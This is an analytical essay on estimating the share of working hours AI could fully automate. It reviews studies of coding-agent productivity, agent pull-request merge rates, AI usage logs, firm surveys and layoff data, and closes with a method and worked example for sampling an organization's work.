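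After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of Jira issues they resolved did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton found no sign that the issues had become bigger, based on predictions of how long each would take an engineer. They attribute the difference to code review. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

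METR's experiments could not have detected a bottleneck in review, because they counted the developer's time but not the reviewer's. A tool could make every developer in such an experiment faster without the team's backlog shrinking any faster.

### Time saved and work automated

Even a perfect measurement of time saved depends on which tasks are measured. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. Her old work now takes six hours instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. But because pull requests now take less time, she uses the two spare hours to write four more. This new mix would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on it is 50%.

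Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of her work lies between the two figures. METR suspects that the issues in its experiments were also somewhere in between, since developers already knew about AI when they chose their work. The difference can be large when a task comes to take very little time, because people then do things they would never have considered worth the time.

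These experiments don't measure A(t), the share of working hours that AI could take over entirely, because in all of them a person remained responsible for each task and could correct the AI or ignore it. Suppose a team has ten issues that take ten hours each. If AI completes two of them alone and is useless for the rest, it saves 20 of the 100 hours. If it instead cuts every issue from ten hours to eight, it also saves 20 hours. An experiment would report the same 20% saving in both cases (ignoring the time needed to hand over the work), but A(t) is 20% in the first case and zero in the second.

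The times of individual issues can help tell these cases apart. In the first case, a fifth of the issues would take almost no human time, and the others would take as long as they do without AI. In METR's early 2025 data, issues instead took longer with AI at almost every point in the distribution.

A slowdown doesn't prove that A(t) is zero, because a developer may spend a long time reviewing an issue the AI has already solved. Three quarters of the developers in that experiment reported reading every line the AI wrote. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on some of the same projects, could often write the core of a solution. But the agents usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so their work would not have counted toward A(t). METR's later study of maintainers found similar shortcomings in code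 that passed its tests.

An experiment could measure both quantities by randomly assigning each issue to one of three groups instead of two. In the first group, a developer would work without AI, and in the second, a developer would work with it. In the third, an agent would work alone and a maintainer would decide whether to merge the result without changes. The third group would be the easiest to fill, since developers who refuse to do an issue without AI have no reason to keep it from an agent.

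## Records of AI use and agent work inside firms

AI agents already submit finished work to real software projects, where no experimenter assigns the tasks and maintainers decide whether to accept the work. Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, analyzed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub. The projects all had more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. Maintainers merged 71.5% of the pull requests.

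| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |

Codex opened almost two thirds of the pull requests, so the overall merge rate mostly reflects that one product. Maintainers merged only 51% of the pull requests from the other four.

Merge rates also depend on whether users screen an agent's work before a pull request is opened. Suppose an agent does 50 out of 100 jobs properly. If it opens a pull request for every job and maintainers merge only the good ones, its merge rate is 50%. If its user reviews the changes first and discards 30 of the bad ones, the same agent's merge rate is 71%. Differences in screening might explain part of Codex's lead, but GitHub has no record of the work that users discarded.

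Merge rates were highest for documentation (84%), changes to a project's automated checks (79%) and changes to the process that turns code into a working program (74%). They were lowest for bug fixes (64%) and performance improvements (55%). The choice of agent made at least as much difference. Maintainers merged 68% of Codex's performance improvements, the type with its lowest merge rate, but only 61% of Copilot's documentation changes.

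A forecaster can't calculate A(t) from these figures. A one-line documentation fix counts the same as a large feature, and Ehsani and colleagues did not measure hours. A merge is also a looser standard than aᵢ, because the agent may have revised the work several times or a developer may have corrected it before the project accepted it.

### Why agents' pull requests fail

Ehsani and colleagues also sampled 600 unmerged pull requests from across the five agents and read the 562 that were still on GitHub.

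| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it in any meaningful way | 228 | 41% |
| Another pull request already did the same work | 142 | 25% |
| It failed the project's automated builds or tests | 99 | 18% |
| The project did not want the feature | 24 | 4% |
| The code was incorrect | 19 | 3% |
| The code was incomplete | 15 | 3% |
| Other reasons | 35 | 6% |

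Reviewers described the code as wrong or incomplete in only 34 cases, or 6%. But the 228 abandoned pull requests were never properly reviewed and may contain as many mistakes as the others. Among the 334 pull requests with a known reason, wrong or incomplete code accounts for 10%, or 40% if failed builds and tests are included.

Many of the other failures involve integration work. A maintainer has to find time to read the change, somebody has to notice if another pull request already covers it, and the maintainers have to want it. One maintainer wrote on an agent's pull request, "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". Four pull requests failed over licensing or ownership, for example because the project required contributors to sign a legal agreement.

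Unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and files and to fail more automated checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. For a pull request with the average 71% chance of being merged, that corresponds to a 68% chance with one failed check and 61% with three.

An agent can write a change in minutes, but a person still has to read it, so opening more pull requests does little good when reviewers are short of time. Similarly, Chen and Stratton found that coding agents inside firms led to more pull requests and longer reviews but no significant rise in resolved issues. Ehsani and colleagues counted review comments and revisions instead of reviewers' hours, so their data can't show how much of the time saved writing code was spent reviewing it.

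Some of the unmerged work was still useful. A maintainer closed one of the "duplicates" because a later pull request had combined several related changes. When a developer asks an agent for three versions and merges the best one, the other two count as failures. Other pull requests were never meant to be merged, including some with "testing DO NOT MERGE" in the title.

Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, looked only at bug fixes. They spent about 100 hours reading 326 closed pull requests, or 18 minutes each, and identified 12 reasons for failure. An organization that wants to know why its own agents' work fails should expect to spend a similar amount of time. Their 8,106 bug fixes come from the same dataset that Ehsani and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

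### Merge rates against test scores

Three measurements of AI bug fixing from about the same period differ widely. METR found that five models passed the tests on about 58% of SWE-bench Verified issues, but that maintainers would have merged only about 23% of the models' attempts. On GitHub, maintainers merged 64% of agents' bug fixes.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the bugs were chosen. The models in METR's study had to attempt a fixed list, whereas people on GitHub send an agent the bugs they expect it to handle. The models also had one attempt, while an agent on GitHub can respond to comments and try again. The maintainers in METR's study judged work for three well-established projects, and some projects on GitHub may have lower standards, especially where the person running the agent also decides what to merge.

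The GitHub rate is also lower because a fix that would pass every test still fails if somebody else fixed the bug first or no one has time to look at it. Neither problem occurs in a benchmark.

The reasons for rejection differ as well. METR's maintainers often complained about code quality, which hardly appears in the GitHub list. They had agreed to review every solution, so they read the bad ones closely enough to explain what was wrong. A busy volunteer can ignore a badly written pull request, which is then recorded only as unreviewed. A forecaster therefore can't use the 64% to correct a test score or to show that METR's maintainers were too strict.

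### Usage logs sorted into occupational tasks

Pull requests cover only software, but AI companies have logs of many other kinds of work. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of Claude's logs into O\*NET tasks.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to analyze conversations without researchers reading them individually. Claude reads each transcript and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted and how the user and the AI worked together. The system then groups similar conversations and gives researchers only totals and general descriptions, with private details removed. For the Index, Claude also matches each conversation to an O\*NET task.

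Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into five types of interaction and counts two as automation. In directive interactions, the user hands over a task ("translate this document"). In feedback loops, the user sends the result back with a correction ("make it more casual"). The other three types, which Anthropic counts as augmentation, or assistance, are working on a task together, asking Claude to check something, and learning.

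| Sample | Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product | API, which lets other companies' software call Claude |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 report | About 50% automation | 77% automation |
| November 2025 | 45% automation, 52% augmentation | |
| February 2026 | 53% augmentation | Automation "decreased sharply" |

The 2025 figures come from Anthropic's September report and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. The 53% figure comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site.

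"Automation" here describes how much the user contributed to the conversation, not whether anyone used the result. A manager who asks for a report, gets a bad one and writes their own still adds to the automation share.

The denominator causes further problems. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and 12% were coursework, so fewer than half were about work. In the API data, Claude Code splits a job into many small calls, and the Index labels each one as a separate task. A coding job that takes 40 calls counts 40 times as much as a reply to a billing customer that takes one. Growth in Claude Code's traffic can therefore change the automation share even if nobody changes how they work.

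The automation share also depends on the product. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical chat conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session took one human prompt. Across all conversations, Claude's freedom to make decisions was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat, on a scale from 1 to 5. About two thirds of this difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so a rising automation share may reflect new software and habits as much as better AI.

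Logs also contain only tasks that people chose to try. According to Anthropic's March report, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the O\*NET tasks in 49% of jobs, and that share hardly changed between November and February. A task may be missing because AI can't do it, because nobody thought to ask, or because employers forbid it. The 49% figure doesn't measure how many hours the tasks take or how many workers in each job use Claude.

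Usage logs leave out people who have given up on AI. In Anthropic's data, users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as assessed by Claude. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrow tasks, and about four after also controlling for model, purpose and country. Long-term users may have learned to use Claude better, but Anthropic notes that the data exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since quit, perhaps because Claude didn't help with their work.

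To learn about work outside the logs, Anthropic asked users how much of their job AI could do entirely on its own. About 9,700 respondents had enough recorded sessions to include. Their estimates were consistently higher than the share of their occupation's tasks that appears in the logs. This may be partly because nobody does every task listed for an occupation, and partly because the survey mostly reached people who use AI a lot. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. People with at least 15 years in their job put the share about ten points lower than people in their first year.

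### Official surveys of firms

Unlike company logs, government surveys include firms that don't use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

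Weighting firms by employment can change the measured rate of AI use. If nine shops have 10 employees each, a factory has 110, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the workers are employed by a firm that does. Neither figure is the share of workers who use AI, because the factory might use it only in its accounts department.

Surveys of individuals show higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. People may use AI without their employer's knowledge, and managers who answer for a whole firm may not count occasional use.

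AI adoption among firms has grown slowly this year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 17% to 20% between mid-December and early May. TechInformed reports that the Bureau of Economic Analysis found a share of just over 21% in the second quarter, and that just over 20% of firms had predicted six months earlier that they would be using AI. Firms' predictions were much less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months but it grew by 14%.

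Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the Census Bureau changed its question about AI use in November 2025. The old version asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and the new one asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A company that used AI only to screen job applicants could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one, so joining the two series would overstate growth in AI use.

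A firm can also answer yes in these surveys with almost any amount of AI use, so one that drafts a single newsletter a month with AI counts the same as one whose agents handle most of its customer service.

### What one heavily automated company recorded

Anthropic has published records of its own workforce, which is probably among the heaviest users of AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one. The company also produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools.

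An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of human work, though. An agent might do a person's full day of work in ten minutes, or spend three hours on something that its user throws away. A ratio of six to one therefore doesn't mean that agents did six sevenths of the work.

The records are more useful as evidence of what people do once agents produce most of the output. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Even nontechnical staff would need about half their working week to read everything their agents write.

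The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown, but the increase was still 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone. This extra work belongs in the denominator of A(t), but a task list drawn up before the agents arrived would leave it out.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software and complex systems, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business (Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*). If an agent's next task isn't worth much, leaving the agent idle does little harm. He also relates the results to a long-standing idea from safety research that new automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it.

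Anthropic sells Claude and encourages its staff to use it, so other firms may adopt AI differently. Independent research tends to find narrower uses. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies, found that firms often applied generative AI to near-routine tasks that were keeping workers from more valuable ones. A record of successful AI projects at such firms would mostly contain the work that was easiest to hand over.

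### Job cuts attributed to AI

Layoffs may be evidence that AI has taken over people's work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 21% of the total, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

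Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 142 cuts in December 2025 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026)) and 38,579 in May 2026 (Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026)). The count was about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. The five months from June to October together had fewer such cuts than May alone. AI did not become much less capable in the summer and then recover, so the count must depend heavily on when a few large employers announce cuts and how they explain them.

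Employers also have reason to choose a flattering explanation for layoffs, since investors may prefer to hear that a company is modernizing rather than that its sales are falling. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* gives the example of the shoemaker Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a shift to AI.

Even when a company honestly attributes layoffs to AI, they may have little to do with AI doing the work, because the company might be cutting staff to pay for data centers or software. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in April that money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs themselves (CME Group (2026)).

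The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts announced plans, which may take years to carry out. It reports that in November Procter & Gamble announced a plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Such a plan shows what managers expect of automation several years from now, and they may change their minds. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cites advice that employers who blame AI should name the work it changes. Announcements that did so would be more useful to forecasters, who could then check whether AI can do that work.

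Layoff counts also miss reduced hiring and cuts to outsourced work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. About two thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI, while only two had eliminated jobs outright, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an account of the interviews on the Chinese business site 虎嗅. Nine had cut outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services.

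### Why use lags ability and sometimes runs ahead of it

An AI may be able to do a task long before a company lets it. It needs permission to act in the company's systems, which carries risks. In Ho's trial, for example, an agent nearly emailed out a garbled article. It also needs the information that staff use. Anthropic discourages unlogged meetings and direct messages, which hide work from colleagues. Most companies still rely on conversations that leave no record an agent could read.

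Liability can keep a person involved even when the AI's work is good. A pharmacist who is legally responsible for each prescription has to check it, however rarely the AI makes a mistake. The task may then have an aᵢ of 1 even though the pharmacist still spends time checking.

Companies also have to reorganize work around the new tool. The people interviewed for *Working with AI* said they often got the most value this way. But staff may resist, and there may be nobody to run a tool that works. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a report on the same interviews in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes companies that built working automation tools and then shelved them. One law firm went back to its old process after employees objected.

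Company records miss some of the time that employees save with AI. One executive found that employees would not report how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs, so that company's time sheets would show no automation.

People may also use AI for work it doesn't do reliably, because generating an output takes little effort and the person who asked for it may not be the one who has to check it. At one company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-written financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. At another, heavy AI users sent the IT team seven pages of AI-generated instructions, which the team had to decipher. A quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed before used AI to build software that monitors filtration rates, and learned from Claude that it was written in Python. Such a program might work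 well for months, but somebody has to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard the same way but decided against it after working out the costs.

A usage log would probably record the forecast, the instructions and the filtration program as successes, since each user got what they asked for. To find out which lasted, someone would have to ask a few months later whether anyone still uses them and how much time people have spent repairing them.

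## How to draw a representative sample of an organization's work

Usage logs and merge records cover only work that somebody decided to give to AI. To estimate A(t), the share of working hours that AI could take over entirely, an organization needs a sample of all its work, including work that nobody would think of giving to AI. As in any survey, the organization decides whose work the forecast covers, lists that work, divides the list into groups, draws from each group at random and weights the results. To test AI on the sample, it also has to save the information the worker had when the job began, turn that into a task and find somebody to judge the output.

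### Deciding what counts as the work

A forecast for an accounts department covers the year-end close as well as a quiet week in June, so a sample from June alone would be misleading. The forecast also covers abandoned jobs, since they took up working hours even if they produced nothing.

In a February 2026 publication on statistical models for AI testing, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As ExecutiveGov explains, benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance across a broader population of similar questions. Running a model many times on the same 90 tickets gives a precise estimate of its accuracy on those tickets. But it doesn't reduce the error from having drawn those 90 tickets rather than others, which also affects a forecast for the whole department.

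A list of work activities helps to find gaps in a backlog. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, record-keeping, coordination and advising. If none of a department's tickets fit under coordination or advising, the department probably does that work without writing it down. The number of statements for each activity (1,732 for analysis and 603 for coordination) can't serve as a weight, because it doesn't measure the hours people spend on that activity.

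### Work that nobody logged

In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers how many hours they had spent on each of 16 activities in the previous five workdays. The 484 who replied had spent about 12% of the week on meetings and other communication, slightly more than the 11% they spent coding. Only 8% of those invited replied, and the survey ran in mid-2024, during a security drive that may have changed how they spent their time. But the method is inexpensive, and an organization can use it to find out how many of its working hours go to tasks recorded in its tracker.

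Calendars are also an incomplete record of work. According to Microsoft's *breaking down infinite workday*, 57% of meetings are ad hoc calls without a calendar invite, and employees get a meeting, email or notification every two minutes. Microsoft's notes on its method suggest that both figures describe the busiest 20% of users, so they are probably too high for everyone else.

Some unlogged work is needed to finish the logged work. Technical writers have to persuade developers to review their documentation and then negotiate over the feedback, and according to *A Second Set of Eyes* (2026), Jira and GitHub don't record any of this. *No Silver Bullets* (2025), a study of how long software tickets take, lists mentoring, pair programming and planning meetings among the activities that tickets may miss. A ticket may also include only one developer's hours for work that several people did together.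 If three colleagues each spend two hours on a problem and only one of them logs the time, the ticket is four hours short.

One way to find work missing from the tracker is to start from finished products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for building tests of coding assistants, tracing accepted changes back to the prompts, reviews and tests behind them. A charity could do the same with a grant application by asking each contributor what they did. This would still miss work that leaves no product, such as an hour spent calming an angry donor. The charity would also have to remove duplicates before drawing the sample, because a job that appears in both the tracker and a contributor's account would have two chances of being selected.

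Industrial engineers use a method called work sampling, in which they record what people are doing at random moments. Each record represents the same amount of working time, so a 40-hour job is 40 times as likely to come up as a one-hour job. The records therefore need no further weighting by hours, and they include unlogged work. However, asking people what they are doing interrupts them, and they may not want to report time spent on things like looking for a lost file.

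### The bias in a list of open tickets

A list of open tickets overrepresents slow ones. Suppose ten tickets arrive every day, and nine close in one day while the tenth takes 30 days. On any given day, about nine quick tickets and 30 slow ones are open. Slow tickets make up 77% of the open list but only 10% of arrivals.

This doesn't work as a rough way to give long jobs more weight, because a slow ticket, like the documentation bug at Microsoft, may involve very little work. Such a ticket may have waited weeks because nobody wanted it or because another team had to act first.

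Real trackers can be even more skewed. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers 11,762 GitHub issues from Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. About 34% were still open. Half of the closed issues closed within about 15 days, but the average was 164 days. The median was 105 days for issues containing a checklist and 14 days for the rest. Issues that mentioned an error closed faster than others. Galaxy's open list would therefore tend to have too many issues with checklists and too few that mention errors.

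The log of completed tickets can have the opposite bias. If a team samples only tickets opened and closed last month, it will miss every ticket that took longer than a month.

In the example with ten tickets a day, the team can list every ticket that arrived in a fixed period, draw a sample from that list, and follow the chosen tickets whether or not anyone finishes them. This is simpler than correcting the open list by giving each slow ticket a thirtieth of the weight of a quick one, because nobody knows how long an open ticket will stay open.

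### Groups and random draws

Most tickets in a tracker are small, so a simple random sample will be mostly small tickets even if a few large ones take up most of the hours. The organization can avoid this by dividing the tickets into groups, or strata, by expected hours and drawing a set number from each.

Jobs of the same length can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. In *Benchmarking Real Work*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the user rohuang calls a task "fuzzy" if it is hard to evaluate because its goal is ambiguous or its result is hard to check. In rohuang's view, long jobs contain more fuzzy work than short ones, and benchmarks leave this work out because their makers favor tasks that are easy to evaluate. AI also seems to do much better on tasks where it can check its own progress, perhaps because such tasks are good for training. If all this is right, benchmarks overstate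 what AI can do on long jobs.

The evidence for the argument is thin. The argument rests on a common belief among researchers, strong results on checkable work such as mathematics, and an impression that models do worse when people grade them. METR's results give the argument some support, since models succeeded less often on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, the second part of the series, applies the argument to sampling. If the hours a job takes a person fully explained how hard it is for AI, any sample of two-hour jobs would give the same success rate. But if fuzziness also matters, picking the most convenient jobs of each length will give a rate that is too high. The post recommends recording several features of each task, such as its labor cost, the time elapsed, what someone would pay for the result, and how much information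 a person had to give the AI during the work. The tester can then look for tasks whose difficulty these features don't explain and add more features to the list.

The feature it favors most is the combined cost of human time and AI use. Few people will now do a long job without AI, and a long job often involves several people whose hours are awkward to add up. One drawback is that this cost falls as AI gets cheaper, even if the job stays the same.

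The reluctance to work without AI also makes A(t) harder to estimate, because A(t) weights each job by the hours it would take a person. If AI has cut a ten-hour job to one hour, using the recorded time gives the job a tenth of its proper weight, even though AI does most of the work. An organization could ask staff how long the job would have taken without AI, but the developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster. Records from before the organization adopted AI may be the best substitute, where they exist.

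A sample can't be divided by every feature at once. Three sizes, two levels of fuzziness and 18 kinds of activity would make 108 groups, more than the number of tasks in a sample of 90. It is better to divide by size, and perhaps fuzziness, and record the other features.

Someone should also check the labels on each sampled ticket. The records of seven of the ten Microsoft bugs contained errors or were misleading, and 10% of the staff who answered Aranda and Venolia's survey said their bug's resolution field was inaccurate. People also disagree about which requests are fuzzy. In *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026), two engineers at Meta sorted 100 requests by whether a test could check the result, and they agreed on 85%.

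Tasks must be selected at random, before anyone knows how they will turn out. If staff choose which tasks to submit, they may pick the tidy ones or leave out the ones they dread. Instead, a program could select tasks at random as people start them, giving larger tasks a higher chance of selection. The organization must record each task's chance of selection to weight the results.

### Saving the starting point

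An AI can only attempt the job that the employee faced if it has the information the employee had at the time. The pipeline in *Benchmarking Real Work* collects this as a by-product of ordinary software work:

1. Before starting, the engineer saves a copy of the code and writes down the general intent, which rohuang calls a "proto-spec".
2. The engineer does the job and saves the result.
3. An AI system expands the proto-spec into a specification that an agent can carry out, and drafts conditions that another AI system could use to judge the output. The engineer may check that the conditions make sense.
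4. An agent attempts the task, and the AI judge or the engineer grades it.

A task's starting point is hard to reconstruct later, so the timing of the sample matters. Jha and colleagues ran into this problem at Meta when they built Harvest, a benchmark drawn from developers' conversations with an AI coding assistant. Meta's internal code search covers only the latest version of the code, and some of its tools expire after 30 days to a year. An agent working on an old copy of the code would therefore have broken tools or search results from newer code. Jha and colleagues instead take the current code, undo only the change that solved the task, and replace the tasks regularly as the code changes.

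Traces of the answer remain in other records. Jha and colleagues removed requests that mentioned the finished change by its number, because the agent could have used the number to look up the solution in Meta's records. An organization that tests AI on office work has the same problem on a larger scale, since later emails and minutes will often refer to the outcome. The agent should see only material from before the job began.

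The snapshot also has to include knowledge that isn't in any file. Harvest's requests use Meta's internal names and refer to earlier changes without explanation. In office work, much of this knowledge may come from conversations in the corridor. The simplest way to capture it is to ask the person who did the task, soon afterwards, what they found out and from whom. Aranda and Venolia got their fullest histories this way, but warned that interviews work only while people still remember what happened.

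How the AI gets this knowledge can change the result. Files of notes about Meta's code raised the success rate of a simple agent by 6.4 points but gave no benefit to an agent with better tools. An organization should therefore test the agent software it would actually use.

Harvest, a benchmark built from code changes at Meta, isn't a representative sample of the company's work. Jha and colleagues narrowed tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks, keeping only changes that came from a single request to the AI assistant and that a test could check. In every case, a developer had also accepted code from the assistant and kept it in the finished change, so the benchmark leaves out work on which the assistant was useless. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 58.2%, and the weakest of the five models solved 42.9%. Meta can use these scores to choose between models, but not to estimate how much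 of its developers' work AI could do.

### What a written-up task leaves out

A specification written after the job is done may contain much of the answer. Suppose an engineer's proto-spec is "the monthly customer export is too slow". The engineer spends seven hours discovering that the program looks up each customer's address separately, then one hour fixing it. A specification based on the finished work might read "fetch all the addresses at once and keep the columns in the same order". A tester would credit an agent that follows this specification with the full eight-hour job, although it did only the work of the last hour.

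Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured a milder version of this effect. They compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an extra detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that bare. They then cut down 381 benchmark descriptions to match the real requests and ran seven models on both versions.

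On average, the models' solve rate was 6.4 percentage points lower with the bare requests. It fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features. For bug fixes, the most helpful information was how the program should behave once fixed, which made a difference of 8 points. Instructions for reproducing the bug made no measurable difference, and neither did casual wording.

The 6.4-point figure is probably an underestimate for an ordinary backlog. All 381 tasks came from benchmarks whose builders had already removed requests that a program couldn't test, so Kim and colleagues shortened clear tasks but included no truly vague ones. But they did not test the strongest models, which may be better at filling in gaps, and their experiment did not let users answer questions or correct misunderstandings, as real users can.

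A test that gives an agent one complete specification would miss most of the new kinds of failure that appear when a person reveals requirements over several rounds. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), where an AI system plays the user, agents sometimes forgot an earlier requirement or broke working code while adding something new. GPT-5.5 solved 29.3% of tasks with a neutral simulated user and 25.3% with a fussy one.

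AI-written descriptions can also be wrong. *BenchMeUp* (2026) describes an AI system that builds benchmarks automatically. In two of the tasks the researchers checked, the system wrote its own incorrect description instead of using the original issue.

An organization can run each task twice. In one run, the agent gets the proto-spec and the saved files, and someone is available to answer its questions. In the other, it gets the full specification. The estimate of A(t) should use the proto-spec run, because that is the job the employee had. The difference between the runs shows how much better instructions would help the agent, though the time spent writing them would reduce any savings.

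### The cost of grading

The people best able to grade an output are usually busy. *Benchmarking Real Work* suggests that all the grading a task ever needs should cost about as much as having a person do the task once, a rule rohuang credits to Thomas Kwa, the lead researcher on METR's time-horizon paper. If each grading takes 5% of the time the task takes a person, the rule allows about 20 gradings. For a six-hour task, that means 18 minutes per grading, and the 20 gradings could cover 20 models or several runs of a few models.

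The 5% figure assumes that the grader has just done the job. Someone who has spent six hours on a problem knows which mistakes are easy to make and can quickly decide whether the agent's version could have replaced their own. GDPval's reviewers, who had not done the task, needed 27% of the time it took a professional to do it. The first few gradings may be quick, but when a new model comes out a year later, the engineer who did the job will have forgotten much of it or left the company.

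Clear failures take less time to grade than borderline work, so grading may take longer as models improve. Automated judges would save time, but the Center for AI Safety's experience with its own judge shows that they need checking against human graders whenever the models change.

Some work, such as exploratory research or writing a strategy document, is too loosely defined for these methods. To include it, rohuang suggests giving an agent a larger project with a clearer goal, so that the agent has to set priorities along the way. A company that can't do that should at least keep such tasks in its sample and have a manager judge the agent's work as they would an employee's. Dropping these tasks would make the sample less representative.

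### A worked estimate

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a team completes 1,000 tickets in a year, taking 6,400 hours in total. For each ticket size, the table gives the share of tickets that a program could test and the share of AI outputs that the team would accept unchanged.

| Size of ticket | Tickets | Total hours | Testable | Accepted if testable | Accepted if not | Accepted overall |
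|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 600 | 600 | 50% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| 6 hours | 300 | 1,800 | 30% | 70% | 30% | 42% |
| 40 hours | 100 | 4,000 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% |

A benchmark builder would keep only the 400 testable tickets out of 1,000. The team would accept the AI's work on 337 of those, a score of 84%. Across all 1,000 tickets, the team would accept its work on 589, or 59%.

Weighting by hours lowers the figure much further. Let Wₛ be the share of all hours in size group s, and pₛ the acceptance rate in that group. Then

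A = Σ Wₛ·pₛ = 0.094 × 75% + 0.281 × 42% + 0.625 × 13% ≈ 27%

Weighting only the testable tickets by hours would give 65%, so weighting can't correct for leaving out the work that is hard to test.

In real data, tickets within a group would vary in length, so pₛ would have to be the share of the group's hours, not of its tickets. When several people have done similar jobs, the team should use the ordinary average of their times, because the hours have to add up to the real total. METR uses the geometric mean for its time horizons and estimates that the ordinary average would be about 25% higher.

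The team would save 27% of its hours only if checking the AI's work took no time. Suppose the AI attempts every ticket and a person spends 15% of the ticket's normal hours reviewing the result. The team then saves 12% of all hours. It loses time on the 40-hour tickets, because the AI has a 13% chance of success on them and review takes 15% of the hours. If the team gave the AI only the smaller tickets, it would save about 13% of all hours. If review took 27% of the normal hours, as it did in GDPval, trying the AI on every ticket would save nothing.

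The team doesn't know the acceptance rates in advance and has to estimate them from a sample. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value because of luck in the draw, is

SE = √( Σ Wₛ² · pₛ(1 − pₛ) / nₛ )

where nₛ is the number of tasks graded in group s. The groups with the most hours have the greatest effect, because Wₛ is squared. With 90 graded tasks, the result depends on how the team divides them among the sizes.

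| Division of the 90 tasks | 1 hour | 6 hours | 40 hours | Standard error (points) | Grading time for one model, at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to ticket count | 54 | 27 | 9 | 7.5 | 29 hours |
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 30 | 4.7 | 71 hours |
| In proportion to hours | 8 | 25 | 57 | 4.2 | 122 hours |

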